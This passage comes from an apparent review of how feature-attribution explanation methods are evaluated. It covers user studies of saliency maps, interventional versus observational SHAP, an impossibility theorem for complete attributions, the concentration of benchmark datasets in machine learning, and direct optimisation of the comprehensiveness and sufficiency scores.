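Even a score that agreed with all the others might not predict whether an explanation helps anyone. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay people. Participants saw images with a network's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was correct. Some saw only this information. Others also saw a map from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the pixels that most support the label. Another group saw a map of the most conspicuous object, made without using the classifier. The last group saw three similar training images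 with the predicted label. The network had labelled a third of the images correctly and a third wrongly, and the remaining third had been altered by an attacker to fool it.

| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
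| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, similar images helped people significantly more than GradCAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. In a study of 11 machine-learning researchers, the six using similar images also did better than the five using GradCAM (76.67% against 68.00%), but with so few people, the size of the difference is uncertain.

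Maps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how common they were. On ImageNet, people who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 84.79% of the time, while people who also saw maps were right up to 88.77% of the time. But the map that ignored the classifier helped about as much. Much of the benefit may therefore come from drawing people's eyes to the object rather than from information about the classifier.

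Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether people were more accurate on images whose maps scored better. They used three scores that compare a map with a hand-drawn box around the object. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations with accuracy were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22. In all other cases, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. With about 160 participants per dataset, 30 test images each, five conditions and 450 images, only about two people judged each image in each condition. This made the measured accuracy for each image very noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. If the true accuracies averaged 80% and typically varied by 20 percentage points between images, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.22. The study also calculated the correlations using only images that the network had labelled correctly, so they cannot show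 whether a good score predicts that people will catch mistakes. The scores measured agreement with a human's box, which Petsiuk and colleagues had already rejected as a measure of faithfulness. The study is a good reason to distrust those boxes, but it doesn't test deletion or any other faithfulness score.

### Can people learn to predict the model?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did test faithfulness scores. They gathered data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants first studied images together with a network's predictions and, in most groups, an attribution map. They then had to predict the network's output for new images without seeing any maps. This prevents a map from simply giving away the answer, and different people took part in each condition, so nobody improved by doing the task twice. The utility of a method after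 $K$ training images is

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied with the maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied without them}}.$$

A value above 1 means the maps helped. Colin and colleagues combined the results of three sessions for each of three tasks. In the husky task, the network used the background to classify dogs and wolves. In the leaf task, it classified leaves that most people cannot tell apart. The ImageNet task used photographs, half of which the network had misclassified.

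| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The maps clearly helped people notice the background in the husky task and helped somewhat with leaves. No method helped on ImageNet. GradCAM was the most useful method on huskies and the least useful on ImageNet, although the differences on leaves and ImageNet are small and each group had only about 30 people. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall, but GradCAM has a slightly higher plain average across the three utilities, at 1.11 against 1.09.

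Colin and colleagues report that none of the faithfulness scores appeared to predict whether or when a method would be useful. Measures of how complex a map looks, or how hard it is to identify what it highlights, were better at predicting when maps would fail. This is the most direct evidence against using faithfulness scores to choose a method for people. But with six methods and three tasks, there were only 18 utility scores to predict, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It was less likely to miss a strong one, at least on the husky task, where the methods differed most.

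### What if the explanation is random?

Seeing an explanation may help people do better for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) therefore gave some participants a placebo, a bar chart of random importances in the same style as the real charts.

The 796 participants on Mechanical Turk compared two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings and chose which would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Dinu and colleagues tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer. Besides the placebo and SHAP, they used the coefficients of ridge and lasso regression, two kinds of linear model. Some participants saw models with 19 features, and others saw models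 with eight more, mostly yes-or-no columns.

| Explanation | Correct with 19 features | Correct with 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random importances | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

SHAP's 69.5% was about 9 percentage points above the 60.2% for random importances, and with 19 features its advantage was only 3 points. Without this placebo, a researcher might have compared SHAP with a coin toss and concluded that it added almost 20 points. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people with useless explanations picked the model with the lower displayed error. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten comparisons with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, very close to the placebo results.

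With 27 features, ridge coefficients did worse than the placebo, which suggests that a real explanation can be worse than a random one. However, participants in the ridge group were judging different models from those in the SHAP group, so the explanation may not be the only cause. Dinu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether novices can pick the more accurate of two models using ranked importances.

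Some automatic scores reward short explanations. In the experiment, participants saw between one and 19 features at a time, and Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number affected the participants' answers.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. They report that standard scores, including sparsity and faithfulness, did not correspond to how clear people found an explanation or how useful it was for their decisions. No version of the Shapley value they tested made the participants more accurate, though explanations made them more confident.

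The claim about usefulness needs some care, because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the scores to predict how clear each explanation seemed and how confident the participant felt. If no version of the explanation improves accuracy, there is no improvement for a score to predict. A score that did predict confidence would be a poor guide here, because it would favour explanations that made people surer without making them right more often.

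### Is it fair to expect a correlation?

Defenders of the scores could argue that the problem is how attributions are displayed. A faithful attribution can still look like coloured static, which won't help someone who cannot read it. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot because their maps were too noisy for users, although Integrated Gradients came first on deletion in LATEC. Colin and colleagues found that visual complexity predicts failure better than faithfulness does, which also supports this explanation. Better displays might therefore reveal a relationship between faithfulness and usefulness that these experiments missed. But if readability matters this much, a faithfulness score alone cannot determine which method suits a particular person.

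The tasks may also have been too easy or too hard. If people can do a task without help, or could not use even a perfect explanation, the methods will hardly differ in usefulness, so there is little for a score to predict. This may well apply to Colin and colleagues' ImageNet task, where people without maps predicted the network correctly only about 60% of the time and no map helped. It doesn't apply to the husky task, where people without maps were about as accurate but GradCAM raised their accuracy to over 80%, and other methods helped much less. A convincing defence of faithfulness scores would have to show that they predict usefulness in tasks like this one.

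Finally, a defender of faithfulness scores can reply that they were never meant to predict human performance. This is a good reply for someone who wants a correct account of a model and will work out for herself what to do with it. But it means that a researcher cannot use a high deletion score as evidence that her method helps doctors or loan officers. It also doesn't explain why the scores give conflicting results about faithfulness itself. An engineer debugging an image transformer may not care how well lay people read heatmaps, but she would still choose Integrated Gradients under LATEC's deletion ranking and LRP Attention under its pixel-flipping ranking.

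## Can one method serve every purpose?

A single best method cannot exist if two purposes require different numbers for the same model and input. This happens with correlated features. In the earlier example of the model $f = x_1$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and both average zero, SHAP can give two different answers at $(1, 1)$, depending on how it calculates the expected output when only $x_2$ is known. If the calculation treats the features as independent, $x_2$ provides no information about $x_1$, and the expected output stays at 0. If the calculation respects their correlation, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, and the expected output is 1.

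| What is known | Expected output, features varied independently | Expected output, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so the attributions are $(1, 0)$. In the right-hand column, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives $(½, ½)$. The engineer who debugs the model needs the middle column's version, which researchers call interventional, while the scientist who studies the data needs the right-hand column's, which they call observational or conditional.

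### True to the model or true to the data?

Some researchers nevertheless argue for one version in general, and Sarpong and Commey describe two opposing positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, because they think using the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur.

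The model $g = 11x_1 - 10x_2$ illustrates the second complaint. It gives the same output as $f = x_1$ whenever $x_2$ copies $x_1$, so nobody could tell the two models apart on real data. But at $(1, 1)$ the interventional attributions for $g$ are $(11, -10)$, while the observational ones are still $(½, ½)$. The large numbers are a useful warning to the engineer, since $g$ would give badly wrong outputs if $x_1$ and $x_2$ ever differed. They would only confuse someone who wants to understand the cases that occur.

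Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational attribution depends on the application. In one example, they trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so that feature's interventional attribution was zero, but its observational attribution was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with features the model did use. An engineer would consider the nonzero attribution a mistake. An auditor might find it helpful, because a model can depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates even if the model's builders left that feature out. However, Chen and colleagues note that the auditor could also find such substitutes by examining the correlations.

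Their example for the interventional version is a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and measured the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But this result was guaranteed, because the log odds in their model are a weighted sum of the features. Each interventional attribution therefore equals the fall in output when the test sets that feature to its average, as with Integrated Gradients in a deletion test that shares its baseline. So the experiment provides no further evidence about what helps borrowers.

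Hancox-Li and Kumar object that real applicants can seldom change one feature at a time. They also see a hidden value judgement in the conclusion that being true to the model is best for most applications, because that conclusion puts understanding the model ahead of understanding its effects on people.

Rejecting the loan test doesn't make the observational version a better guide for borrowers. Suppose that $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is hours worked, and that working more raises income. An applicant can then raise her score by working more, although the model ignores her hours. Suppose instead that $x_2$ is spending, which rises because income does. Spending more won't raise her score. If the data look the same in both cases, the observational attributions are $(½, ½)$ in both. To advise her, the bank has to know what causes what, which neither version of SHAP shows.

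The case for the observational version comes from biology. Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response, summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. This suits a biologist choosing genes for further experiments, who doesn't want to miss a relevant gene because the model happened to keep a correlated one instead.

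The biologist could also solve the problem by changing the model. When Chen and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight among correlated features, the interventional values did about as well as the observational values had on the lasso. This took seconds, while estimating the observational values took six hours. One method can therefore serve both the bank and the biologist if the biologist can train a different model. An engineer who has to explain a model already in use doesn't have this option.

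### Can a better score settle the dispute?

Scores for attributions can also favour one method. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, examine scores that compare attributions with the model's outputs at artificial points around the input. By definition, the method that best fits those points gets the best score. If the score uses squared errors and adds Gaussian noise to the input, the best method is a form of LIME, which approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks towards zero. If the score instead replaces feature values with their averages and uses suitable weights, the best method is SHAP.

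Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE, which uses only real cases. It takes the features with the highest attributions, finds the cases most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the case being explained. They tested it on models that relied on a protected attribute such as race but were designed to make LIME or SHAP attribute their predictions to a harmless feature. AXE rated the explanation that revealed the protected attribute higher in all ten settings, whereas two scores based on artificial points failed to do so in three and seven settings, respectively.

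However, AXE cannot distinguish the model's real input from a copy. If $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, the cases most similar on $x_1$ are also the most similar on $x_2$, so an explanation that ranks $x_2$ first gets the same score as one that ranks $x_1$ first. This may not matter to the scientist, but the engineer needs to know which input the model uses. Similarly, if a model uses race, an explanation that ranks a close substitute first could score almost as well as one that ranks race first.

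### The same attribution, opposite advice

Methods can also fail to serve two purposes when there is only one feature and nothing for it to be correlated with. Compare the models $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0:

| | $f(x) = x$ | $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Output at $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution from any complete method | 1 | 1 |
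| Output at $x = 0.9$ | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Output at $x = 1.1$ | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| Slope at $x = 1$ | 1 | −1 |

When a model has only one feature, a complete method must give that feature the whole difference between the output and the baseline output, which is 1 in both models. If the output is a credit score, a borrower should raise $x$ under the first model and lower it under the second, but she cannot tell from the attribution which model is being used.

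The attribution of 1 still correctly explains why the score is 1 and not 0. For the second model, explaining the score requires a positive number, but describing what happens if $x$ rises requires a negative one, so no method can do both with a single number per feature.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for a wide range of models and questions. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test about how the output changes as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. The null hypothesis is that the model $f$ belongs to a set $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$, for example the models whose output rises with the feature, and the alternative is that it belongs to a set $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$, for example the models whose output falls. The user sees only the attributions $\Phi(f)$ for one input and applies a rule $h$ that turns them into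 a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

The rule has two measures of quality. Specificity is the probability that she correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability that she correctly rejects it. Both refer to the worst case, the model for which her rule does least well:

$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f)).$$

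Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability $\tau$ gets a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which sum to 1. Theorem 3.3 states that for any method that is complete and linear, and any rule $h$,

$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h).$$

The user therefore has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP are both complete and linear.

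The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the neighbourhood is usually enough. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question near the input with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

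The two example models show why the theorem holds. Both have an attribution of 1, so the borrower must reject "the output rises with $x$" with the same probability $p$ for both. She is right about the first model with probability $1 - p$ and about the second with probability $p$. To build such pairs in general, Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model fixed near the input and change it around the baseline. Completeness ties the attribution to the difference between the model's outputs in the two regions, so this change can produce any attribution for the same behavior near the input.

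An auditor looking for spurious features has the same difficulty. For the model $f(x) = x^2 - x$ with a baseline of 0, the feature gets an attribution of zero at $x = 1$, even though raising $x$ to 1.1 changes the output from 0 to 0.11. In the earlier example of a function that climbs to 1 and then stays flat, the feature gets full credit at $x = 2$, even though small changes there have no effect. Sundararajan and colleagues used that function to show a weakness of the gradient, but an auditor who asks about small changes would want the gradient, which is zero at $x = 2$.

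### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem applies only to someone who relies on the attributions for a single input. If the borrower could also see the attribution at 1.1, which is 1.1 for one model and 0.88 for the other, she would know what to do. She could also choose a closer baseline, such as 0.9. The attributions at $x = 1$ would then be 0.1 and −0.08, and she could correctly decide what to do from their signs. The theorem's first assumption excludes this choice if the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood she asks about. A complete method may therefore serve a local purpose if someone chooses the baseline for that purpose.

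The proof also doesn't apply to linear models. If the output is a weighted sum, dividing an attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline gives the weight, which is enough to answer every question about that feature. The proof doesn't cover the observational version of SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it. With only one feature, the two versions of SHAP are identical, so both fail on the example of the two models.

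A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the worst case. A single pair of models is enough to prove it, and training on real data might rarely produce such a pair. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the average over a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at $x = 1$ a complete attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models. For example, if $n = 2$ and the baseline values have mean zero and mean square 0.75, the attribution is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The signs then differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

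The proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, although the proposition doesn't state this condition. With a single baseline value of 0.9, which satisfies the stated conditions for $n = 2$, the signs differ for only about 1% of the models. So even the average result depends heavily on how far the baseline is from the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, but this requires a limit on how sharply the models can curve. At $x = 0$, the functions $f(x) = 0$ and $f(x) = 100x^2$ both have a slope of zero, but a step of 0.1 changes the second output by 1. For any fixed step, some function curves enough to cause this problem. The claim holds if the limit is known and the step is small enough. Such a limit wouldn't help the complete methods, since neither of the two example models curves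 sharply and they still share an attribution.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion about the gradient and extend it to other kinds of explanation. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that match the known prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows these models to a less complex set. A set's complexity is roughly how well its models can fit random labels. By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when slopes and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP when the trees are known to be shallow.

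Günther and colleagues conclude that without such knowledge these explanations give no tangible information about the model. That is a little too strong, because a slope rules out every model with a different slope at that point. But the slope doesn't limit what the model does a definite step away, which is what a borrower needs to know. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust a model is, or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around the input.

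### Recourse and spurious features on real data

To find out whether ordinary trained networks cause the same problems, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and tested the attributions on 20 examples per network. For each feature they examined, they made 20 copies of the example in which only that feature varied, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The copies provided the correct answers to two questions:

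- For recourse, is the average output higher when the feature is raised than when it is lowered?
- For spurious features, does the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparable cases?

They then predicted these answers from the attributions, using 40 different thresholds. They used the signed value for recourse and the absolute value for spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

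The recourse results for SHAP may partly reflect how the experiment used the attributions. Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 3, and an applicant is one unit below the average. Her attribution is −3, so treating a negative attribution as advice to lower the feature gives the wrong answer. Dividing −3 by her distance from the average, −1, gives the correct slope of 3. The rule can fail even on a linear model, where the theorem doesn't apply. No value in the data is below its feature's minimum, so using the minimum as the baseline avoids this sign reversal. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline than with the average.

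Bilodeau and colleagues chose this rule because other researchers use attributions this way. Their results are therefore good evidence against a common practice, but a user who took the baseline into account might do better. The image results are harder to interpret. They concern single pixels, which few people would ask about, and changing one pixel may hardly affect a confident network. With ranges below 1%, the output sometimes didn't change at all at the computer's level of precision.

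### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that once a user has defined her question, she answer it by running the model on changed inputs. In the example of the two models, answering the borrower's question takes two evaluations, at 0.9 and 1.1.

Questions about several features at once are more expensive. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any combination of changes to $m$ pixels, each by up to $\delta$, can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. She also knows that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the largest change in any pixel. She tries $n$ random combinations and calls the model sensitive if any of them changes the output. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, she never raises a false alarm about a model that ignores the pixels, and her sensitivity is

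$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{m}\right)^{n}.$$

They calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity of over 90% for a watermark of ten pixels, with $L = 1$, a 5% change in the pixels and a 1% change in the output.

This figure is too low for the worst case. The formula assumes that the combination with the largest effect is surrounded on all sides by others that also have some effect. If the largest effect occurs only when every pixel changes by the full 5%, half of that surrounding range is missing for each pixel. The chance that a random combination has any effect then falls by a factor of $2^{10}$, and the auditor needs about 22 million evaluations.

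She can do much better by choosing the combinations systematically. If she divides each pixel's range into three equal parts and tries the midpoints in every combination, she needs $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ evaluations. One of these combinations is always close enough to the one with the largest effect to reveal it. But the number of evaluations triples with each additional pixel, reaching about 3.5 billion for 20 pixels.

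The borrower's two evaluations take less work, but she usually can't run the bank's model herself. The bank would have to run it for her, after finding out which changes she could realistically make and what else would change with them. Testing whether she could then act on the answer would require a trial with real applicants.

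## Do fixed benchmarks steer research towards favoured directions?

Researchers rarely run such trials, and Hancox-Li and Kumar suspect that fixed benchmarks also affect which methods researchers invent. They warn that favouring a few benchmarks risks "channelizing new methods into a few directions", but they don't test this. For the warning to be right, three things have to happen:

1. A good benchmark score becomes a condition for publishing a new method.
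2. Researchers design their methods to raise that score.
3. As a result, they build fewer methods for goals that the score leaves out.

A researcher who claims that scores decide publication would have to show that reviewers reject methods with poor scores, or none, when the work is otherwise as good. The claim that scores shape methods would need evidence that methods changed after a score became common. The hardest claim to establish is that benchmarks kept other methods from being developed, because it concerns work that nobody did. The researcher would have to compare the field with a field or period that lacked the benchmark, and rule out other reasons for any difference, such as the cost of working with real users.

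### Breiman's definition of importance

Hancox-Li and Kumar trace one favoured direction back to Leo Breiman. Statisticians had mostly used feature importance to decide which variables to keep in a simpler model, which they hoped would describe a real phenomenon. In 2001, Breiman argued that they should stop assuming a particular process had generated their data, and should judge models by how well they predict. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote. He also judged importance by prediction, so that a variable matters if deleting it seriously harms accuracy.

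Permutation importance shuffles a column instead of deleting it, which can give a different result. In the earlier example of the model $f = x_1$ with a copy $x_2$, retraining without $x_1$ doesn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling $x_1$ worsens the model's predictions. A bank can delete $x_1$ and retrain to find out whether it can stop collecting it, while an engineer can shuffle $x_1$ to see that her model uses it. According to Hancox-Li and Kumar, Breiman never worked towards a satisfactory theoretical definition of importance. They add that the statisticians Brad Efron and Bruce Hoadley argued against his conception in published replies, so the field could have developed differently.

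This history shows that one influential person's priorities can shape what a whole field measures. It is weak evidence about benchmarks, though, because Hancox-Li and Kumar attribute the survival of permutation scores to practical advantages, such as needing little computation, rather than to success on a benchmark. Breiman's definition also didn't replace the alternatives, since methods such as SHAP and LIME ignore accuracy.

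### How scores became a condition of publication

There is more evidence about machine learning as a whole. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark for prediction consists of a problem, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the practice to DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 1985, a manager there with a small budget for speech recognition wanted to see what the money achieved. He proposed a competition in which systems would transcribe recordings they had not been given before. The team with the most accurate system would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods.

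Other areas of machine learning copied the idea. Koch and Peterson write that a state-of-the-art score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major publication venues. They also give learning from little data as an example of a goal that became less prominent. Early papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which encouraged researchers to develop algorithms that needed few examples. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced these plots.

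In 2012, a neural network beat every rival by a wide margin in the ImageNet competition. Research on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013, while research on other approaches stayed at about the same level and so became a smaller share of the field. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks. If a contribution counts only when it sets a new record, the safest career choice is to improve the current best method slightly.

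The history of benchmarks suggests that they don't steer research towards favoured directions on their own. Researchers also used them from 1987 to 2011, when decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all had periods of success. Koch and Peterson attribute the later shift towards large neural networks to the combination of benchmarks with graphics processors, very large datasets and investment by technology companies. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes an influence in both directions. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled, and these networks were harder to judge in any other way because they were opaque.

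### How concentrated is the use of datasets?

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured concentration directly. They took 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning research, and counted how often researchers in each of 133 task areas used each dataset between 2015 and 2020. They summarised the counts with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If $x_i$ is the number of uses of dataset $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average over $n$ datasets, then

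$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

Multiplying the Gini coefficient $G$ by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of datasets, corrects for small samples. A corrected value of 0 means that researchers use every dataset equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one. By 2020, the median task area had a corrected coefficient of 0.60. An area with five datasets would have this value if researchers used one dataset 68 times and each of the others 8 times. Adjusted for the size and age of the task areas, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 over the period, though by less in language processing.

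Koch and colleagues also found that researchers often borrow datasets from other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their systems on data made for that purpose. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses. Four of the eight leading face-recognition datasets had funding only from corporations, the US military or the Chinese government. Koch and colleagues suggest that such institutions may shape research through the benchmarks they create, but say that evidence for this claim is beyond the scope of their study.

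Concentration can rise without anyone narrowing their work. Suppose an area has two datasets with 50 uses each, which gives a coefficient of 0. If researchers then add eight specialised datasets and use each one twice, the coefficient rises to 0.74, although the area is now more varied. This may partly explain the observed rise, because researchers in most of the task areas studied had created more datasets than they had borrowed. The study also counts datasets, not methods, so it can't show whether researchers stopped developing certain kinds of method. And it covers machine learning in general, where Koch and colleagues regard some concentration as healthy because a benchmark is useful only if enough people adopt it.

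### Can a benchmark open up a field?

Many researchers credit benchmarks with the progress of machine learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because using them breaks the statistical rule against testing repeatedly on the same data, yet they worked. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that ImageNet set off the deep learning revolution. He recalls that many researchers looked down on neural networks until they saw striking results on a test they all understood.

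The first DARPA competition had a similar effect. In 1987 it compared a rule-based speech recogniser with a statistical one, of a type that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly that year and decisively the next. The share of words transcribed correctly was a crude measure, since it ignored which words mattered to the meaning of a sentence, but it settled a question that years of argument had not. A benchmark can therefore end a favoured approach's dominance as well as establish it.

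Complaints about narrowness are also older than deep learning. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) objected that a popular archive of datasets had drawn too much effort into classification and regression, and quoted a similar complaint from 1992. In 2026, *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* still argued against judging work by benchmark numbers. It adds that the winning model often depends more on the choice of test set than on the models themselves. If so, benchmarks may steer research partly at random.

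Whether a rising score would mean the same thing for explanation methods as it did on ImageNet depends partly on how easily researchers can raise the score without improving anything else.

### Optimising a score directly

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, show that for some popular scores this is easy. They study two relatives of the deletion and insertion tests, which they describe as by far the most widely used scores. For a text of $L$ words, let $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ be the text without its $l$ most important words, and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ the text with only those words. Comprehensiveness $\kappa$ and sufficiency $\sigma$ are

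$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\big], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(\hat{x}^{(l)})\big].$$

A good explanation should have a high $\kappa$ and a low $\sigma$, so Zhou and Shah use the difference $\kappa - \sigma$ as their target. An explanation solves a score if no other explanation of the same input does better on it. Computing $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ requires only the model and a ranking of the words, so a computer can simply search for the best ranking. Their sentences averaged 19 words, which allow about $10^{17}$ rankings, so they used a shortcut called beam search:

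1. Try each word as the most important one and calculate its contribution to the score.
2. Keep the best 100 partial rankings.
3. Extend each of these by every remaining word, and again keep the best 100.
4. Continue until the rankings include every word, then choose the best.

With the credit model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 5)$ and features set to zero when absent, the search has only two rankings to compare. $\kappa - \sigma$ is 0.67 with $x_2$ first and −0.67 with $x_1$ first. However long it runs, the search will put $x_2$ first, which is the wrong ranking for the applicant.

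Zhou and Shah tested the search on a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They also checked whether the search did well only on the measure it targeted. In one check, they counted how many words they had to remove, in order of importance, before the label changed. For two others, they assigned labels at random and trained models on texts with planted clues, either an added sentence or systematic changes to small words such as "a" and "the". They then measured what share of the planted words the methods ranked at the top.

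| Method | Target score $\kappa - \sigma$ (higher is better) | Words removed before the label changes (lower is better) | Planted sentence found (higher is better) | Planted small words found (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 39.6% | 0.60 | 0.49 |
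| Occlusion | 0.469 | 40.6% | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 54.5% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 72.3% | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The search clearly beats the other methods on the measure it optimises. Even a faster version that kept only one partial ranking at each step scored 0.697, and it took 0.38 seconds per sentence compared with 4.75 for LIME. Zhou and Shah expected critics to invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it, but they conclude that their results largely dispel this worry.

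The search also does best on the number of words removed, which shows that it isn't just exploiting a quirk of the target. But that check, like the target, is a removal test. The search is only average on the planted clues. It did much better, at 0.92, when only one class of text contained a planted sentence. Zhou and Shah attribute this to the close match between that test and the way the target works. All the results come from one dataset of film reviews.

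The gradient shows what a field could lose by selecting methods on one score. It has the lowest target score of any real method, but it finds the planted sentences slightly more often than the direct search does. If reviewers accepted only methods with a high $\kappa - \sigma$, they would reject the gradient.

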